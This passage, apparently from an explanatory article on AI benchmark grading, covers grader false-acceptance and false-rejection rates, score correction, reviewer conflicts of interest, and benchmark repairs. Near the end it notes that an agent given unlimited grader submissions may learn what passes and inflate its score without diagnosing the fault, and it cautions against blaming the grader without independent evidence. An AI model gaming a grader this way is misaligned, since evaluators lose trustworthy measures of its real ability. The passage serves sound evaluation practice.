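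The table also gives the grader ceiling. The grader accepted 152 of the 174 correct answers, so an agent that got everything right and wrote in the same way could expect to score 152 / 174, or about 87 percent. This matches the corrected score only by coincidence.

The false-acceptance rate, b, is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, which here is 8 / 26, or 31 percent. It is easy to mistakenly divide by the number of accepted answers instead, which gives 5 percent. That figure is low because this agent gave few wrong answers, so someone who reads only the accepted answers could think the grader is reliable even though it accepts almost a third of the wrong ones.

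### Correcting a score without a new review

A developer may want to use these error rates on the next agent without repeating the work. Rearranging m = b + Jq gives

q = (m − b) / J

In the example, a is 22 / 174 = 0.126 and b is 0.308, so J is 0.566. For the measured score of 0.80, the formula necessarily gives 0.87 because a and b were calculated from the same answers. If the next agent scores 84 percent, the formula gives (0.84 − 0.308) / 0.566 = 94 percent.

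That figure is correct only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the new agent's answers. If the new agent writes in a plainer style and the grader rejects only 5 percent of its correct answers, J is 0.642 and the corrected score is 83 percent, eleven points lower. The measured score is the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell from it which corrected score is right.

A checker's error rates shift as the models it judges improve. Gupta and Joshi report that, as models got stronger, a checker working without reference answers went from catching 68 percent of their wrong answers to catching 17 percent. It also rejected 49.0 percent of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. One pair of error rates can't describe such a checker, and rates measured on an older, weaker model would badly overstate how many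 wrong answers it catches now.

The formula also magnifies errors, turning a one-point error in the measured score into an error of 1/J points in the corrected one. That is about 1.8 points here and ten points at J = 0.1. In the example, uncertainty about J is the bigger problem. J is about 0.77 if only 2 of the accepted answers are wrong and about 0.26 if 26 are, while the ceiling only falls from 88 to 86 percent. So the review is large enough to estimate the ceiling fairly well but too small to correct other agents' scores. A corrected score above 100 percent, like the 106 percent that Datacurve's error rates imply for SWE-bench Pro, is a clear sign that the rates don't fit the scores.

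### Why perfect repeatability proves little

A rule-based grader gives the same verdict on the same answer every time. If it graded the 200 answers in the example again, the score would still be 80 percent, and it would reject the same 22 correct answers. Repeating the test therefore shows that the grader is consistent, but not that its verdicts are right.

Caban gives the example of a check that looks for "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France. The wrong answer "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" passes every time. Reliability statistics measure how far two raters agree, and here there is no second rater. For this reason Caban treats reliability as undefined for the graders of τ-bench, OSWorld and SWE-bench, and declines to put a number on the validity of their verdicts. Only a comparison with independent judgements can show whether a fixed rule tests what its designers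 meant to test.

A preprint by Gurram, cited by Caban, found that a substring grader agreed with human annotators barely more than chance, with a kappa of 0.049. A single GPT-4o-mini judge reached 0.567, and the two annotators agreed with each other at 0.835. The judge agreed with the annotators much more than the substring grader did, even though its verdicts may vary between runs and the substring grader's do not. A panel of three judges did worse than the single judge, at 0.432. Caban acknowledges that these figures come from one benchmark and do not carry over to others. Yet 26 of the 55 papers in Caban's survey reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different failings, so the share in the whole field may be lower.

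### Reviewers with a stake in the result

Many of the people who correct scores have a stake in the result. A company that audits a benchmark on which its own model scores poorly gains from every failure it overturns. The benchmark's developers may prefer to defend their questions, and the maker of a competing benchmark gains from finding faults in them.

Evaluators can also be drawn towards finding that models fail. Epstein wrote and repaired the questions and reference answers for AusClinBench, and set the threshold for whether leading models know the rules well enough. After seeing the results, he raised it from 90 to 95 percent, which made it easier to conclude that models fail. He discloses the change and justifies it on clinical grounds, arguing that an error rate of one in ten is too high for decisions about subsidies and vaccines. The best model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137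 questions correctly. Its confidence interval of 87.1 to 96.0 percent includes both thresholds, so the result is inconclusive at either one. But if two of those 127 answers were marked correct only because the reference answer was wrong, correcting them would put the whole interval below 95 percent, and the verdict would be that models fail. No second expert has yet checked the reference answers.

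Reviewers can reduce the influence of such interests, though not remove it, by writing the rules for overturning a verdict before they see any results and by applying every correction to every model. When Epstein corrected the rheumatic fever answer, he rescored the stored responses of all 28 models. Each score moved by 0.7 points, up or down depending on which rule the model had given. If reviewers also publish their decision on each question, outsiders can repeat the calculation with the doubtful decisions reversed, which nobody can do with OpenAI's two audits.

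### Scores before and after a repair

Repairing a benchmark makes it a different test, and what changed determines whether evaluators can reuse old responses. If only the grader or a reference answer changed, they can regrade any responses they kept. If the question changed, they have to run the models again. The rheumatic fever correction involved both situations. Epstein could rescore the answers that models had given to the question alone, but not the answers they gave with the source in the prompt, because that source was the outdated one. He now lists those 28 results as unmeasured.

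Dropping questions also changes the mix. In the physics audit, GPT-5.6-Sol had often correctly solved problems whose reference answers were wrong, so the dropped questions were not simply ones it couldn't do. The cleanest remedy is to run a few models on both versions, as SciCode-Verified's developers did with twelve, so readers can see how much of a score change comes from the repair. Without that, the old and new scores can't be compared, just as scores from the two versions of CORE-Bench can't.

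### When to stop revising

An agent or developer who suspects the grader should stop revising only when the same failure occurs on work that someone has independently shown to be correct. Independent evidence could be a solution that an expert worked out without seeing the agent's answer, a proof that a proof checker accepts, or a measurement. The agent's confidence and the tests it wrote for itself don't count. Agreement from other models is a reason to look further, but it isn't proof, as the vaccine question shows.

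The reference solution to the Pylint task in SWE-bench passes the hidden tests because it contains the function name they expect, `get_annotation`. Its pass doesn't show whether the tests would reject a sound patch that uses another name. To find out, the developer can change only the suspected detail in the reference solution, here the function name, confirm that the program still behaves the same, and grade it again. If it now fails, the name is the cause. If it passes, the fault is probably in the agent's patch, which still needs work.

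In the earlier water report example, the agent lost one point for omitting "leakage rate" and another for omitting "water use fell". A person could give the same program a report that they have checked against the brief and the meter readings. If that report includes the leakage rate and gets the point, the agent's omission was a real error. If it correctly states that use rose and loses the other point, the agent should keep its own correct sentence and flag the program's fault, which excuses only that lost point.

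Often no verified solution is available. The agent may have to stop because time or money runs out, but it should call the failure unresolved rather than blame the grader. The developer should run the test where possible, because an agent that can submit unlimited trial answers to the grader will learn what passes and may use that to raise its score instead of diagnosing the fault.

Evaluators should report the raw and corrected scores together, with enough detail for a reader to judge the difference. For the 200 tasks above, a fair report would give a raw score of 80 percent and a corrected score of 87 percent, with a range of 78 to 90 percent. It would also include the reviewers' names, the benchmark version, the grader's settings, and the fact that reviewers overturned 22 of 40 rejections and 2 of 40 sampled acceptances. Models whose results nobody reviewed should keep only their raw scores.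 Gan and colleagues report a raw score of 30.9 percent and a corrected score of 38.2 percent for GPT-5.5 on WebArena-Lite in its best setting, but they did not review the Qwen models in the same table, so a fair comparison with Qwen has to use the raw score.
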